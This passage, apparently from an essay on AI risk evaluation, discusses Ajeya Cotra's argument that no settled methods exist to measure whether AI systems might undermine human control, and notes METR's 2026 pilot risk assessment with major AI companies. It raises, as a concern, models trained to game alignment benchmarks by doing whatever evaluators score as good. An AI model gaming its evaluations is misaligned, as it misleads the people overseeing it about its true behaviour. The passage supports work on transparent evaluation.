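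Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the latent-knowledge report, makes the broader criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught their models to game the benchmarks. This is the same ambiguity as the reporter's, but in the model under test, which may have learned either to behave well or to do whatever its evaluators score as good behaviour.

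Outside reviewers can learn more if companies give them more to examine. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, but METR had agreed to the October review before that announcement and didn't have such access.
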